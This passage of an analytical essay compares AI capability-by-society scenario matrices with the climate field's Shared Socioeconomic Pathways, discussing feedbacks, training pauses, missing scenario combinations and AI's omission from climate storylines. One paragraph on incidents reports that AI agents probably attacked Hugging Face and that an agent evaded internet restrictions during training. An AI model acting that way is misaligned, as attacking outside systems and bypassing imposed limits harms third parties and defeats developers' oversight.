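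The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become much better at tasks that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at management or medicine. A general capability index would then show only part of the change. The feedback would also matter less to society than the research figures would lead one to expect, at least until the gains spread to other work.

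### Incidents and policy slow development

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that was preparing its latest models for release. The pause followed the discovery that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and the company delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped using some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes that pause to an agent that had evaded restrictions during a training run.

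These pauses show that incidents can slow development, but their effect was small compared with the gaps between rows in a scenario matrix. If time horizons double every four months, a complete two-week halt makes them about 8% shorter than they would otherwise have been. Moving a scenario from the 170-hour row down to the 40-hour row would take a halt of about eight months, and moving it from 2,000 hours to 170 would take about 14 months. A treaty or a long public backlash might halt development for that long, but the pauses of 2026 mostly lasted weeks.

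The same kind of incident can raise or lower AI capability, depending on the society in which it happens. In the Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy scenario, a serious incident sharply reduces the growth of training compute. In Decentralised Mayhem, an ending of The Plateau, a wave of cyberattacks increases it, because developers train larger closed models to defend against them.

### What missing combinations mean

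If these feedbacks are strong, some combinations of technology and society should be impossible. Existing scenario sets lack some combinations, but this may reflect the scenario writers' assumptions.

The UK's GO-Science scenarios are hardly evidence that the most capable AI allows only one kind of society. Their highest capability level has only one scenario, Take-Off, which has an arms race rather than cooperation. But GO-Science wrote five scenarios for three levels, so at least one level had to have a single scenario. The Centre for Future Generations gave its own Take-off scenario two endings, one of them with developers spread more widely across the world.

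The Centre for Future Generations left out a scenario with an arms race but no automated AI research because it expected governments to give AI a lower priority without such automation. This is plausible, but governments might also compete for ordinary military or economic advantages. GO-Science has scenarios of this kind. In Slow Burn, where capability is lowest, AI is central to military operations and governments restrict trade in what is needed to build it. In Open Frontier, where capability is equally low, geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains.

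The two sets do not flatly contradict each other. AI in the UK scenarios speeds up research without fully automating it, which might be enough to meet the Centre's threshold of a threefold speed-up. The Centre also defines an arms race more strictly, as large projects by both the US and Chinese governments. Still, the UK experts found intense rivalry credible at a modest level of AI, while the Centre's experts discarded a similar combination. The Centre calls its method heuristic and accepts that people judge plausibility differently.

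The Centre has a firmer basis for another exclusion. Where there is no international agreement, it rules out one developer being at least a year ahead of all others while the leading US developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. If the front-runner is American, these two conditions contradict each other by definition.

AI researchers could test a missing combination as climate modellers did, by asking teams with different economic models to build it. If most teams failed for the same reason, such as a lack of money for chips, the dependence between technology and society would probably be real. If some succeeded, readers could examine the assumptions that made the combination possible.

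### Climate research has feedbacks too

A defender of the matrix could reply that climate change and climate policy alter societies too. Van Vuuren and colleagues knew this when they designed the framework, and they describe the separation as a methodological choice that makes the SSPs easier to use. They let modellers revise parts of a storyline when policy or climate damage would change it. AI scenario writers could do the same.

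Whether this works depends on how much of a change the feedback returns each round and how many rounds fit into the scenario's period. Suppose a climate feedback returns a tenth of each change every 25 years. After a century, or four rounds, the original change has grown by 11%. If an AI feedback returns 0.59 of each change every year, the change reaches 2.3 times its original size after five years. The climate storyline needs a small correction, while the AI storyline may need rewriting. The 0.59 is from the research loop above, and the other figures are invented.

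The available evidence suggests the difference in speed is real. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. When they assumed modest economic gains from AI and weak climate policy, climate damage lowered the share of output invested in AI by 0.12 percentage points in 2050 and 0.47 points in 2100. By contrast, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

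But climate feedbacks can be substantial. When Ye and colleagues assume that AI transforms the economy as the Industrial Revolution did, climate costs under weak policy cancel about a quarter of AI's economic gains. In that case, too, a climate modeller would have to change the storyline considerably.

Re-specification also works better for some AI storylines than for others. A storyline about rivalry between blocs can remain recognizable at 40 or 2,000 hours, although the blocs would spend more on AI in the higher row. A storyline in which investors abandon AI is inconsistent with a 168-fold increase in training spending. Authors could reduce the problem by leaving AI investment out of their storylines, much as the SSPs leave out emissions, and stating separately who pays for the AI in each row.

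A short horizon can also make separation safer. Chip factories take years to build, so this year's investors have limited influence on next year's supply. A researcher studying the labour market in 2027 could reasonably take the level of AI as given. In a scenario that runs to 2035, the feedbacks have time to change both the technology and society.

### Who chooses the level, and how fast it arrives

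A row in the matrix can depend on society's decisions, even though it looks like an external condition. If AI is at 40 hours at the end of 2030, this could be because research reached a limit, investors withdrew, or governments agreed to restrict training.

The cause still matters after 2030. A society that restricted AI by treaty has inspectors, data on who owns chips and some experience enforcing the treaty. It may also have developers who could train a much stronger model within months if the treaty collapsed. If research has instead reached a limit, the society may have no inspectors, but it may also face no sudden jump in AI capability. A government that planned for 40 hours without knowing the cause could prepare for the wrong danger.

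The climate framework records such choices in its shared policy assumptions, but *Narrative and quantitative analysis of democratic principles in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* finds that its storylines underrepresent participation, accountability and justice. An AI matrix could repeat this omission by treating the technology in its rows as the choice of a few companies and including everyone else only in the social conditions in its columns.

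The level at the end of 2030 also leaves out how quickly AI got there. Suppose AI's time horizon reaches 170 hours on the last day of that year in two scenarios. It passed 40 hours about eight months earlier in the first scenario, where it doubles every four months, and about 25 months earlier in the second, where it doubles once a year. Both scenarios are in the same cell, but hospitals in the second have had two years to improve their security against the weaker systems.

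A very fast transition could also affect the technology itself. The Centre for Future Generations considered a separate parameter for a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. It left the parameter out because such a jump would mainly make misaligned systems more likely, and alignment already had its own parameter. A matrix with only a capability score and a storyline would omit that effect from both axes.

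### A technology missing from the climate storylines

The SSPs show what can happen when a storyline leaves out a technology. Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways* that AI could affect every driver in the SSPs and might soon make today's scenarios obsolete. Fan, Wilson and colleagues, who define digitalization to include AI, find in *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* that the narratives do not explicitly mention it, apart from one small reference in SSP5 in connection with global institutions. The SSPs do vary in how fast technology develops, but mainly in energy.

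Fan and colleagues try to fill the gap with projections for 62 countries. They use past data to relate a country's level of digital transformation to its income per person, research spending and population, then apply that relationship to each SSP. Under SSP3, up to 45% of the people in these countries would live in places with relatively low levels of digital transformation in 2050.

The method models how society affects digital technology, but not the reverse. SSP3 keeps its slow economic growth however digital technology might affect it. Fan and colleagues chose this approach because they wanted to add detail to the SSPs without changing their structure. But it cannot show whether AI would turn these societies into different ones, which is the question Carlsen and colleagues raise.

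Ye and colleagues let AI change the economy, and the results vary along both axes of the climate matrix. All the figures assume weak climate policy.

| | Without AI | AI with effects like earlier information technology | AI with effects like the Industrial Revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in GDP per person in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of CO₂) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
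| Additional warming in 2100 | None | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |

These results come from one simplified model, and the two AI cases are meant as lower and upper bounds. *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures*, which looks only as far as 2040, finds a smaller effect. Depending on AI growth and policy, total CO₂ emissions by 2040 range from 11% above to 1.4% below a baseline without AI. Its scenario framework treats AI growth, AI policy and climate policy as interacting.

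Henrik Carlsen describes several possible responses in Rylander (2024), *How will artificial intelligence influence climate science?*. Researchers might give up on long-term societal scenarios because the uncertainty is too great, or replace fixed storylines with a database of influencing factors that they combine to suit each study. A database would make it easier to add a forgotten technology, but studies that chose different factors would be harder to compare.

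The SSPs could omit AI and remain useful for years because AI had little effect on emissions or incomes when researchers wrote them. An AI matrix modelled on them would leave AI's effects out of its storylines to avoid counting them twice. An author can probably describe a country's population in 2035 without mentioning AI, but describing its wages, trade or armed forces that way would be much harder.
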